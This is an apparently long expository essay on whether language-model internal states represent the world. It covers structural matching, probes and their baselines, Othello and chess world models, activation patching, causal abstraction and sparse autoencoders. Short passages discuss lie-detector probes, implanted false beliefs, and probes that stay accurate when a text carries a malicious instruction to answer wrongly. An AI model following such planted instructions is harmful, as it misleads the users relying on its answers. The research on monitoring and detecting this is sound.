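There are exactly four ways to match the points to the towns, because p can stand for any of the towns and that choice determines the rest. The point q must stand for the town two miles from p's town, s for the town one mile away, and r for the town at the other end of the diagonal, √5 miles away. Someone who knew only the distances could not tell whether p stood for A or for C. If only relative distances matter, the points would also fit the corners of any tabletop twice as long as it is wide.

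This kind of symmetry can arise in real models. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025) describes a model that plans routes on a grid and represents each position's two coordinates along perpendicular directions. A square grid can be turned or flipped in eight ways without changing any distance.

The problem gets much worse if any relation may count. We can pair four spoons one-to-one with the internal points and define a relation that holds between two spoons exactly when a chosen relation holds between their points. Logicians treat any set of ordered pairs as a relation, so this one is legitimate, and it gives the spoons the same structure as the model's map. The same construction works for any collection with as many things as the map has points.

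The mathematician Max Newman made this objection in 1928 to Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world. If any relations are allowed, someone who says that the world has a certain structure is saying only that it contains enough things. Similarly, someone who claims that a model's activations match the world under *some* relation has told us almost nothing about the activations.

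Putnam later used a related argument about language. Suppose a rule π rearranges all the things in the world, pairing each thing x with another thing π(x). We can then reinterpret every name that referred to x as referring to π(x), and every predicate that applied to x as applying to π(x). If "Paris" now refers to a spoon, "is a city" applies to that spoon, so "Paris is a city" is still true. Every other sentence made up of names and predicates also keeps its truth value. So even if a model never wrote anything false, its sentences would fit an enormous number of strange interpretations, as would those of a person who never said anything false.

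### Natural relations and richer structure

One reply is to count only natural relations, such as distance or being earlier than, and to exclude relations that someone has put together pair by pair. This rules out the spoons, but it doesn't rule out any of the four assignments of the towns, because they all preserve ordinary distance. Natural relations can also match by coincidence. Williams imagines that distances among states of a frog's brain happen to match distances among asteroids in a distant galaxy, but nobody would conclude from this that the frog represents asteroids.

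Adding more structure to the example rules out some assignments of points to towns. Suppose a fifth town, E, lies on the road from A to B, half a mile from A. Only A and E are half a mile apart, and only E and B are a mile and a half apart. E is the only town in both pairs, so the point that belongs to both matching pairs on the map must stand for E. This also settles the points for A and B, and then those for C and D, leaving only one assignment. Real towns are scattered irregularly, so a map of a whole country will usually fit it in only one way.

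Experiments support this. Ramidi and Scharp cite work by Roads and Love, who found that concepts become easier to match across text, images and sound as the number of concepts grows. Ramidi and Scharp also describe an experiment in which Schnaus and colleagues matched a vision model's categories to a language model's without any paired examples. In a test with ten categories, this method classified 51.1% of images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The translator vec2vec probably works for a similar reason, since a million passages are unlikely to form a symmetrical pattern.

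Richer structure also makes coincidental matches, like the frog's asteroids, very improbable. It is less helpful for ruling out rival interpretations that match for a reason. The statistics of text about cities resemble geography because geography influenced what people wrote. If we add more towns to the comparison, the text probably contains some information about their locations too, so the statistics remain a serious candidate for what the map represents.

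Gurnee and Tegmark did not face the problem of the four towns, because they knew which name had produced each activation. They compared the activation for "Tokyo" with the coordinates of Tokyo, so they identified the city by its name rather than by the shape of the map. If the causal theory is right, the name's history had connected it with Tokyo before anyone looked for a map.

### Whether the model uses the match

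Williams draws on the philosopher Nicholas Shea to divide exploitation into two conditions. The one he calls causal sensitivity requires that the relation among the internal states affect what the system does. Shea gives the example of neurons, which may differ slightly in colour. Someone could match these differences to relations among objects in a person's surroundings, but the colours represent nothing, because processing in the brain does not depend on them.

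The other condition, success relevance, is that the system must do better at its task because its internal relations match the external ones. This excludes the asteroids, since their positions make no difference to whether the frog catches flies.

Some evidence suggests that language models meet the condition of causal sensitivity. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that when a model answers a question about the capital of Poland, some layers add a vector that changes the likely output from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When they added the same vector as the model was about to write "China", the likely output became "Beijing". The vector had no effect in 37% of cases. Williams takes the experiment as a hint that models use the differences between activations, as a map made of such differences would require.

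Chen and colleagues (2023) came closer to testing success relevance. They found directions for latitude and longitude in two models and shifted a city's activations along them. When the shift moved a city away from its true position, the models became much worse at naming its country.

Williams has two reservations about this result. Both models had only learned to predict text, so he thinks their success should depend on whether an answer is probable, not whether it is true. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and most people went on writing "Warsaw", "Warsaw" would still be a successful prediction. He would apply a different standard to a model whose further training had rewarded true answers. His second reservation is that Chen and colleagues did not test whether the models were instead relying on a match with word statistics.

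He therefore proposes testing cases where the facts and the statistics differ. For example, "Australia" probably occurs with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra". Researchers could adjust the activations to fit either the real pairs of countries and capitals or the common word pairs more closely, and see which change improved the model's performance more. Fitting the real pairs could help more even in a model that only predicts text, because to imitate a writer who is bad at geography, the model might first compute the real capital and then replace it with a wrong one.

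The most detailed evidence that a model uses an internal map comes from a much narrower system. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) studies a model trained on random routes through Manhattan, each consisting of a starting point, a destination and a series of turns. Earlier researchers had tried to reconstruct the model's map from the routes it produced. They got a tangle of streets that do not exist and concluded that the model was far from having learned the real map.

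Beckmann and colleagues found an accurate map inside the model. They could identify 99.6% of the intersections from its activations with at least 90% accuracy. They then replaced the activation for the taxi's current position with the one for an intersection next to its destination. For 99.3% of the intersections they could test, the model's next move reached the destination from the new position in at least one trial. The model made illegal turns mainly when the patterns for different intersections interfered with one another, so that it no longer represented its position correctly.

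They conclude that the model meets the conditions of structural match and exploitation, and the experiment with the taxi's position is good evidence that it does. But it is still unclear whether the map is of streets or of permitted sequences of turns. Earlier researchers generated the training routes from the street map, so the two have exactly the same structure. Intersections that allow the same turns also tend to have similar activations. This similarity is useful for predicting the next turn, but it would be odd in a map of Manhattan, because such intersections can be miles apart.

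### Planets without gravity

A model can also do very well at a task without the structure people would expect it to use. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted where planets would go next with an R² above 0.9999 on systems it had not seen. They wanted to know whether it had learned Newton's law of gravitation, under which the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them.

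They trained the model further to predict this force, giving it the correct answer at 1% of the points on the orbits in our own solar system. It did badly on the rest. They then trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of other systems, and used a program that searches for a formula to fit the model's predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were wrong. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one mass. When they instead gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple prediction method and ran the program on its predictions, the program recovered Newton's law every time.

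Vafa and colleagues found that Othello models tended to treat two different positions alike if the same moves were legal in both. The Manhattan model grouped intersections in a similar way. In both cases, part of the internal structure reflects which tokens may come next.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure with orbits partly to the way the planets' positions entered the model. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 tokens, and the model had only partly learned which tokens stood for neighbouring positions. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise during training. When their model received only a planet's last two positions, a probe recovered the forces almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.999. When it received 100 positions, the probe recovered the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit about as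 well, but the forces less accurately, with an R² of about 0.9. The model that received 100 positions made better predictions. Liu and colleagues compare it to Johannes Kepler, who described orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them.

Accurate predictions therefore do not reveal which structure a model has, since at least two structures can predict orbits accurately. A model's states could also be about planets even if it lacks a force law. Kepler did not know the law either, and his ellipses described the orbits of real planets. Unlike Kepler, Vafa and colleagues' model learned from computer-generated orbits, so its training data did not come from actual planets, and recovering Newton's law exactly would not have changed that.

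## What do probes and interventions show about what an internal state represents?

Researchers used a probe to find the map of Manhattan inside a model, then changed an activation to test whether the model used the map. Most claims about what a model's internal states represent rest on these two methods, and both can mislead.

To train a probe, a researcher runs the model on many texts whose labels she already knows. To find out whether activations record that a statement is true, for example, she might use a few thousand statements, each labeled 1 if true and 0 if false, and save the activation h at the last token of each. A linear probe computes sigmoid(w·h + b), where w is a vector of the same length as h, b is a single number, and the sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b to bring the output close to each statement's label, while the model's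 own weights stay fixed. The researcher then tests the probe on statements she left out of training. A nonlinear probe uses a small neural network instead of w·h + b, so it can pick up patterns that no single direction captures.

High accuracy on the new statements shows that the activations contain enough information to predict the label, but not that the model uses this information. Similarly, a detective may be able to tell where a man has been walking from the mud on his boots, even if the man never looks at them.

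### What the probe learns by itself

A probe may also score well because it has learned the task from its training examples, with little help from the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. Their probes used activations from ELMo, an early language model, to predict whether each word was a noun, a verb or one of 43 other types. They also created a control task, which randomly assigns each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags, so that "dog" might be tagged as a preposition wherever it appears. Because these tags are unrelated to grammar, a probe has to memorise which tag goes with which word.

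Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 95% on the real labels and 92% on the random ones has a selectivity of 3 points. Its 95% is weak evidence about the activations, because this probe can learn almost any labelling of words. If another probe scores 90% on the real labels and 60% on the random ones, its selectivity is 30 points, and its accuracy is better evidence even though it is lower.

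Hewitt and Liang's linear probe scored 97.2% on real part-of-speech tags and 71.2% on random ones, while their nonlinear probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Which layer looked better also depended on the measure. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but their selectivity, the gap between their scores on real and random tags, was higher on the second.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether control tasks isolate what a probe has learned. The paper extracts labels by prompting the model instead of training a separate classifier on its activations. This method scored 74.48% on the control task's random tags, which made it look unselective, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. The objection seems right because a random tag depends only on the word, and activations usually carry information about which word the model is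 reading, so they help with the control task.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, takes high selectivity as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the property. That is a little too strong, because the text may give the answer away without any memorising of words. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore compares each probe with a floor, which is the best score a classifier can get from a simple description of the input, such as the short strings of letters in it. The ceiling is the best score possible from the full input. Garg then calculates how much of the gap the probe covers:

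(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

With a floor of 0.8 and a ceiling of 1, a probe that scores 0.9 covers half the gap. Some published results look much less impressive when compared with a floor. Probes predicted the age, gender, education and socioeconomic status of a chatbot's users from the chatbot's activations with 94% to 98% accuracy, but a classifier that saw only the text of the conversations scored 92% to 98%. The conversations were role-plays meant to reveal these attributes, so Garg concludes that the scores do not show whether the model represents its users. Letter patterns in the names of places in New York City also predict where the places are almost as well as Llama 2's activations do.

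### Harding's three tests

A probe that scores well above the baseline shows only that a state carries information. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) adds two criteria that many philosophers of cognitive science accept. On her account, a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern could misrepresent the property. She proposes a test for each of the three criteria.

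The test for information is whether someone can train a successful probe. Let Z be the property and h the activation. The information that h carries about Z is

I(Z;h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z beforehand and H(Z|h) is the uncertainty that remains once h is known. A probe's expected error, in the standard measure called cross-entropy, can't be lower than H(Z|h). A probe with a small error therefore guarantees that h carries at least a certain amount of information.

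To test whether a model uses a piece of information, a researcher removes it and checks whether the model's output gets worse. In one of Harding's imaginary examples, BERT has been trained to classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, and it wrongly labels "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical. Someone suggests that BERT misclassified "waltzes" as a verb, which assumes that BERT uses the distinction between nouns and verbs. If it does, its classifications should get worse when a researcher changes its activations so that probes can no longer tell nouns from verbs.

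This change is difficult to make properly. Nobody knows how the later layers extract the information, so every plausible probe must fail after the change, not only the one the researcher trained. The change must also leave other information intact. A change meant to remove whether a noun is singular or plural might also scramble information about sentence structure, and then researchers could not tell whether the model's mistakes came from losing the information about number. Harding's safeguard is to check that probes for other properties still make the same predictions after the change.

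To test for misrepresentation, a researcher starts with a mistake like the one about "waltzes" and changes the activation until probes classify the word as a noun. If BERT then accepts the sentence, its original activation had misrepresented the word.

Many experiments amplify a state instead of removing it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to text about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and to pictures of it. When Anthropic's researchers amplified the feature and someone asked for the highest-calorie food at McDonald's, the model answered, "The Golden Gate Bridge itself." This shows that the feature can affect what the model writes, but it is weaker evidence about what the feature does at its normal strength, which Harding's test for use is meant to find out.

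*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects Harding's third criterion. It argues that misrepresentation explains nothing by itself, and that tying representation to a particular task makes claims about it less general. But errors are especially useful for determining what a state is about, because rival interpretations differ on when the state is wrong.

But the researcher has to supply the correct label. For the model trained on text from before 1980, labels based on present-day medicine and labels based on the beliefs of the time would lead to opposite conclusions about the state behind its answer about grapefruit juice. Harding's tests can show that a model uses a state in a way that fits a set of labels, but they don't test whether those labels are the right ones.

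### The Othello board

The Othello experiments come closest to carrying out these tests in full. Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. When a player places a disc, every line of the opponent's discs trapped between it and another of her own flips to her colour. One move can therefore change the colour of discs placed many moves earlier.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves, each game written as a list of squares. They never gave it the rules or showed it a board. After training, its most probable next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. They trained another copy after removing every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. When tested on games with that opening, this copy's most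 probable next move was illegal only 0.02% of the time, so it hadn't simply memorised games.

Li and colleagues next trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong about at least 20% of squares, not much better than the roughly 27% for linear probes on an untrained network. The best nonlinear probe was wrong about only 1.7%. But a nonlinear probe might have computed the board itself from information about the moves, as *Agentic Large Language Models* warns. Nonlinear probes on the untrained network still got about a quarter of the squares wrong, which is evidence against this.

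The linear probes had failed because they were trained to detect the wrong property. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, noticed that the model predicts moves for both players in turn. Its activations record whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. A direction that corresponds to black discs on one move therefore corresponds to white discs on the next, so a linear probe for colour does badly. When Nanda and colleagues relabelled the squares as "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy.

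*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe works even on a one-layer version of the model, which raises the question of how much of the board a probe could recover from the moves alone. Garg's baseline for Othello, a classifier that is given which player placed each disc but ignores flips, scores about 80%. The linear probe for black and white scores 74%, so the placement of discs accounts for its success. The probe for "mine" and "yours" scores 99%, which closes more than nine tenths of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy, so the activations contain the effects of flipping.

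To test whether the model used this information, Li and colleagues altered its activations until the nonlinear probe reported a different colour for one disc. They compared the model's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board, and counted as errors the illegal moves it included and the legal moves it missed. The alteration reduced the average from 2.68 errors per case, when the model was still predicting moves for the original board, to 0.12. Nanda and colleagues got much the same result by simply adding a vector to the activations at each layer. They also erased discs, which reduced the errors from 2.73 to 0.02.

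Half of Li and colleagues' test boards were positions that no sequence of legal moves can produce, and the edits worked on those too, with an average of 0.06 errors. In an ordinary game the moves determine the board, so a state that matches the board could also be a summary of the moves. An unreachable board has no legal sequence of moves to summarize, yet the model still predicted moves that fitted the arrangement of discs. That is easier to explain if the state stands for the arrangement.

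The model's representation of the board doesn't explain everything it does. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the model often had the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the complete board. Once most squares are full, simpler clues may be enough to predict a legal move. Edits to the board representation still worked late in the game, so the model probably has more than one way of finding moves. It also seems to work out the board with many separate rules that each cover a small area, rather than with one compact procedure. Together, those rules could still produce an accurate representation.

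*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeats the research with seven kinds of model, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and reports more direct evidence that models learn the layout of the board. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) concludes that the original network systematically understands the game.

The result may not extend to other games. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 models on chess games. In ordinary play, the models with the most training data predicted legal moves at least 99.75% of the time. But against most of the 24 models, an opponent that chose its moves to provoke an illegal reply nearly always succeeded.

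Balogh and Jelasity also trained linear probes to recover the position of the pieces. They had the opponent choose the moves that made the probe's board as inaccurate as possible. If the models relied on that board, this should have been a good way to make them play illegal moves. Against the models trained on random games, it worked less well than choosing moves at random. When models trained on large sets of games did play an illegal move, the probe's board usually showed that it was illegal. The activations contained the information needed to avoid the mistake, but the models apparently didn't use it. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board recovered by the probe plays no causal role in most of their models.

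This result calls for caution because the chess probes read the last layer, where a model may already have finished using the board to choose a move. The successful edits in Othello also changed earlier layers. Still, the chess models are a good example of a probe extracting information that a model doesn't seem to use, at least at that layer.

### Truth and negation

Truth is harder to probe for than the state of an Othello board, where anyone who knows the rules can compute the correct label for every square. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) examined two methods of finding out from activations what a model believes. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained a classifier on statements labelled true or false. Collin Burns and colleagues had avoided labels by searching for a direction that assigns opposite truth values to a statement and its negation.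 The tests used LLaMA 30B, according to a short version of the paper, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*.

Levinstein and Herrmann found that both methods fail to generalise "in very basic ways". Probes that worked on plain statements failed on negated ones. A probe might, for example, have learned to detect whether the words in a statement are associated. "Paris" and "capital of France" are, which is a good sign that "Paris is the capital of France" is true, but they are just as strongly associated in the false statement "Paris is not the capital of France".

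Training probes on more varied statements seems to fix their failure on negations. Garg re-examined probes that Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark had trained on statements about cities, including negated ones. The probes were 96% to 99% accurate on negated statements about Spanish translations of English words, a subject missing from their training. A classifier given only the wording did no better than chance. The earlier failure was therefore due to the probes themselves, and the activations did contain the information they needed.

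However, Garg also found that wording alone gave 97% to 99% accuracy on two sets of statements comparing numbers, so a probe's high score on those sets means little. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that existing methods rest on three flawed assumptions, and propose a probe with more than two classes. A two-class probe has to classify every sentence as true or false, even one the model has no information about.

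Levinstein and Herrmann also think that such methods are unlikely to work for conceptual reasons, even if models have beliefs. One difficulty is that a researcher can label only statements whose truth she knows, and well-informed people accept nearly all of those she labels as true. A probe could therefore score just as well by detecting whether people accept a statement. Searching for a probe that gives opposite verdicts on a statement and its negation doesn't help, because people who accept a statement generally reject its negation.

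To separate the two properties, researchers need cases in which they differ, such as the false claims that Slocum and colleagues implanted. In those cases, the truth probes' results mostly matched the claims in the training documents rather than the facts. A probe that detects a model's beliefs should produce this result, but so would a probe that detects what people write.

### Dormant pathways

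Interventions show what happens when a state changes, so they seem more reliable than probes, but an intervention can succeed by making a model work in a way that it never normally does. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates this with activation patching, in which a researcher saves an activation from a model's run on one text and substitutes it for the corresponding activation in a run on another. If the model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Paris" after receiving an activation from "The Eiffel Tower is in", that activation probably matters for the location.

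Researchers often want to replace only one direction, v, because they suspect that it carries a single property. Let h_A and h_B be the activations for the two texts, and v a vector of length 1. The patched activation is

h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers. The first differs between the texts, but no later layer responds to it. The second could change the output, but it is always 0 in normal use, and Makelov and colleagues call its direction dormant. Let h_A be (2, 0) and h_B be (−2, 0), and let v be (1/√2, 1/√2), which points halfway between the two axes. The formula adds (2, 2) to h_B and gives (0, 2). The nonzero second number changes the output, so v seems to carry the property that distinguishes A from B. But if the researcher had replaced the entire activation, the second number would have stayed at 0 and the output would not have changed.

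They found the same effect in a real model, which had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". They used a standard method that searches for directions with a large effect on the output. Patching one such direction in a layer that contributes almost nothing to this task reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that patching the whole layer increased this preference by 8%.

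This also helps explain edits like the one that made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Makelov and colleagues show that such an edit is roughly equivalent to patching one direction and can work by activating a dormant pathway. A successful edit therefore does not prove that the model stored the fact in the weights that the researchers changed.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that such effects can still be meaningful. The layer might contain two directions that both carry the property but normally cancel out, so that patching one of them reveals something real. Makelov and colleagues think this is possible but unlikely, because their results suggest that suitable directions exist in a great many layers. They still accept patching in some cases. In another part of the same model, they found a direction for the same property and confirmed its role by tracing how the model computes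 with it.

*Whose Effect Is It?* points out that if we distrusted every direction whose effect is larger than that of the whole activation, we would also distrust the one Makelov and colleagues confirmed. It adds that checking the size of the edit isn't enough either, because an edit can activate a dormant pathway without being unusually large.

The Othello edits are less open to this objection. Li et al. and Nanda et al. used probes of the board state to choose their edits, rather than searching for changes that produced the desired moves. To explain the results, a dormant pathway would also have had to produce the right set of legal moves for hundreds of different boards.

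### Mappings that fit anything

Researchers can use a method called causal abstraction to test whether a model carries out a whole algorithm, not just whether it uses one property. They write down the algorithm and propose which parts of the model's activations correspond to each variable. They then change a variable in the algorithm and make the corresponding change in the model. If the two outputs agree across many such changes, the algorithm counts as a description of what the model does.

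In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Denis Sutter and colleagues proved, under fairly weak assumptions, that almost any algorithm passes this test on almost any network if the mapping can be as complicated as the researchers like. They even fitted an algorithm for the task about Mary and John to untrained language models that could not do the task.

Roughly, this is possible because different inputs usually produce different activations, so a complicated enough mapping can work like a lookup table that assigns each activation whatever value the algorithm requires. Newman similarly objected to Russell that almost anything has the right structure if any relation is allowed.

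The usual reply is to allow only simple mappings, and most researchers use linear ones. This rules out lookup tables, but it assumes that models store information along directions in their activations. For Othello, linear mappings worked only after Nanda and colleagues found the right labels. Before that, a researcher who relied on this assumption would have concluded that the model did not represent the board. Another safeguard is to repeat the search on an untrained network, as Li and colleagues did with their probes. If a mapping fits the untrained network equally well, its success with the trained one shows very little about what training produced.

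In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) question whether researchers should look for a single correct way to divide up a network. Biologists describe the same animal in terms of organs, cells or molecules, depending on what they want to explain. On this view, several algorithms can be acceptable descriptions of the same model if each helps people predict and control it. An algorithm that also fits an untrained network would probably not meet that condition.

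### Who has which property

Probing for one property at a time can miss part of a text's meaning. "Greg is a nurse and Laura is a physicist" contains the same names and jobs as "Laura is a nurse and Greg is a physicist", so detecting all four items does not show who has which job. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) tested whether probes could recover complete facts from a model's activations. After a passage about a chest with a key in it, for example, a probe should classify "the chest contains the key" as true and "the chest is empty" as false. It can also classify a fact as undecided if the passage leaves it open.

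Jiahai Feng, Stuart Russell and Jacob Steinhardt (2025) extended this approach in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*. They use separate probes to detect names and properties, then match each name with its properties using binding vectors, the tags that Feng and Steinhardt had found earlier. If the text says that Greg is a nurse, "Greg" and "nurse" have similar tags, so the method produces the proposition WorksAs(Greg, nurse).

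The probes, trained on simple sentences made from templates, also worked on short stories with the same content and on Spanish translations, so they probably had not learned only the templates' wording. The propositions they produced also stayed accurate in some cases where the model's answers did not, such as when the text contained a malicious instruction to answer wrongly, or when the model followed a stereotype about men's and women's jobs. The probes could therefore sometimes reveal more than the model's reply about what it had taken from the text.

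So far, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt have shown this only for a fixed list of names and properties. If a text says that Greg is a beekeeper and the list doesn't include beekeepers, the probes can't detect it. The probes also identify people only by name. Two texts about different men called Greg, both nurses, would produce the same proposition, and we would need to know something about where each text came from to tell which Greg it was about.

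## Can an internal state be described accurately in plain words?

A probe can detect only what a researcher has thought of in advance. Researchers have developed two kinds of tool without this limitation. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations into features, and a person or a language model then labels each feature. An activation describer is a language model that receives another model's activation and describes it directly. Both produce descriptions in ordinary English, which are easy to read but much harder to check for accuracy.

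### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

As Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) explain in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a single unit, or neuron, in a network often responds to several unrelated things. The simplest way to take a network apart, which is to study its neurons one at a time, therefore works badly. According to a popular hypothesis called superposition, a network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction in activation space. The directions overlap, but this causes little confusion if only a few of the properties are present at a time.

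A sparse autoencoder, the tool that Ferrando and colleagues used to find features for familiar names, is a small separate network that tries to recover these directions. Its encoder converts an activation x into a long list of numbers, z₁ to z_m, most of which are zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of directions:

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m + b.

Each direction d_j is a feature, the full set is the dictionary, z_j measures how active feature j is, and b is a constant vector. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce the average of

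‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m).

The first part is the error in rebuilding x. The second penalizes feature activity, which pushes the autoencoder to use few features, and λ sets the balance between the two. Some newer designs limit the number of active features directly. The dictionary usually has far more features than the activation has numbers. For example, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders with 73,728 features on a small Gemma model whose activations contain 2,304 numbers.

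This formula does not reward features for being understandable, so someone has to work out afterwards what each one responds to. Following a common procedure, Korznikov and colleagues collected up to 15 of the passages that most strongly activated a feature and had GPT-4o-mini write a short description of it, such as "sentiment terms". A second copy of GPT-4o-mini then received the description and 100 passages, half of which activated the feature, and predicted which ones did. The description's score is the proportion of correct predictions, so guessing would score about 0.5.

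A high score can't show whether a feature is about grapefruit, the word "grapefruit" or people's beliefs about grapefruit, because labels for all three would lead the second copy to pick out nearly the same passages.

### The bridge or talk of the bridge

The best-known feature of this kind is the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, which Anthropic's researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. It responds to mentions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, and amplifying the feature made the model mention the bridge in an answer about fast food.

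A label that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge seems to fit the feature better than one that lists words and shapes. The feature cannot stand for the English words "Golden Gate Bridge", because it is also active where those words are absent. It might stand for a long list of names in different languages and certain arrangements of towers and cables, but the items on that list have little in common except the bridge. The best way to predict whether a new photograph will activate the feature is to check whether the photograph shows the bridge.

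The evidence that the feature represents the bridge is weaker when the alternative is that it represents talk of the bridge. A French sentence about the bridge is still talk of it, and a photograph of the bridge in a prompt is a good sign that the conversation will be about it. The steering experiment doesn't distinguish the two interpretations, because amplifying a feature that represented the current topic would also make the model bring up the bridge. If anything, the answer about fast food fits the second interpretation slightly better, because the experiment seems to have changed the subject.

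A more informative test would use a picture in which the bridge is visible but irrelevant. Suppose a user asks about the breed of a dog in a photograph that has the bridge in the background. A feature for the bridge should be active, while a feature for the bridge being the topic of conversation should be much less active.

The two interpretations are also more similar than they seem. A library's catalogue entry for a biography of Napoleon is about a book, but explaining what the entry records about the book requires mentioning Napoleon. Similarly, a state that represents a passage as being about the Golden Gate Bridge is at least indirectly about the bridge. Rhee treats features for particular things as indirect evidence that models have a derivative form of reference, but denies that these features show that models refer as people do. That conclusion seems reasonable for the bridge feature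 if its label is accurate.

### Features that skip cases

A label may describe the passages that activate a feature most and still be wrong about its range. Suppose a model has two perpendicular directions of length 1, g for landmarks in general and s for what is distinctive about the Golden Gate Bridge. When the model reads about the bridge, its activation is g + s. An autoencoder could rebuild this activation with a landmark feature and a bridge feature, each with an activity of 1, for a total of 2. It could also use only a bridge feature that points along g + s, with an activity of √2, or about 1.41.

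Training favours the second solution because it has a lower loss. The landmark feature then stays off when the text mentions a particular famous landmark. Researchers call this feature absorption, and Korznikov and colleagues list it among the known problems with sparse autoencoders. Chanin and colleagues studied it in features for the first letter of a word, which can stay off for some words that begin with that letter. So an inactive feature is poor evidence that the model does not represent the property the feature is labelled with.

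Autoencoders also miss many directions. Korznikov and colleagues tested four designs on artificial activations, each made by combining about 20 of 3,200 known directions. They gave each autoencoder the right total number of features and the right number to activate at a time. When some directions were common and others rare, like the things people write about, all four designs accounted for 71% of the variation in the activations. But three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

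If real activations behave similarly, an autoencoder is likely to miss features for things that few people have written about, such as an obscure basketball player. When all the directions were equally common, the best design found 99.9% of them, while another found only 3 of the 3,200. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations well whether it has found almost all of the directions that produced them or almost none.

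### Labels from untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the whole procedure to networks that had learned nothing, much as Hewitt and Liang used random tags to test probes. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and replaced the weights with random numbers. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations and had a large Llama model write labels for 100 features from each autoencoder. In many cases, particularly with the larger models, these labels predicted when the features would be active about as well as labels for the trained models did.

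In a further control, the researchers gave each occurrence of a word a new random vector, and the labels then predicted activity little better than chance. This helps explain the result. Even a network with random weights responds similarly to each occurrence of "bridge", so its activations carry information about which word is in the input. The label "the word 'bridge'" may be quite accurate for a feature of such a network, but it describes only the input, not anything the network has learned.

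Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens activated each feature. In the random networks, a feature usually activated on one or a few tokens. In later layers of the trained models, features depended less on particular tokens. By this standard, the Golden Gate Bridge feature looks like a product of training, since there is no reason to expect random weights to produce similar activations for the bridge's names in different languages.

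Korznikov and colleagues instead used a trained model and restricted what the autoencoder could learn. In their most successful version, each feature had to stay close to a randomly chosen direction. Labels for these features scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary autoencoder. Classifiers that used only a few of the features were nearly as accurate, at 0.69 compared with 0.72. The features also worked as well as ordinary ones for edits such as trying to make a model place Paris in Japan while still treating its inhabitants as French speakers.

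This is less damaging to sparse autoencoders than it sounds, because features kept "close" to their random starting directions could still change considerably. Each feature's cosine similarity with its starting direction, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, had to stay at or above 0.8. A feature of length 1 can satisfy this by combining 0.8 of its starting direction with 0.6 of any perpendicular one. In 2,304 dimensions, almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to one chosen at random, so each feature could still move a long way towards almost any useful direction.

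When the researchers fixed the directions completely, an autoencoder accounted for only 58% of the variation, down from 85%. When they instead randomly fixed which inputs would tend to activate each feature, only about 30% of the labels scored above 0.7. Training therefore improves the features, but the usual scores measure that improvement poorly.

### Probes, features and Texas

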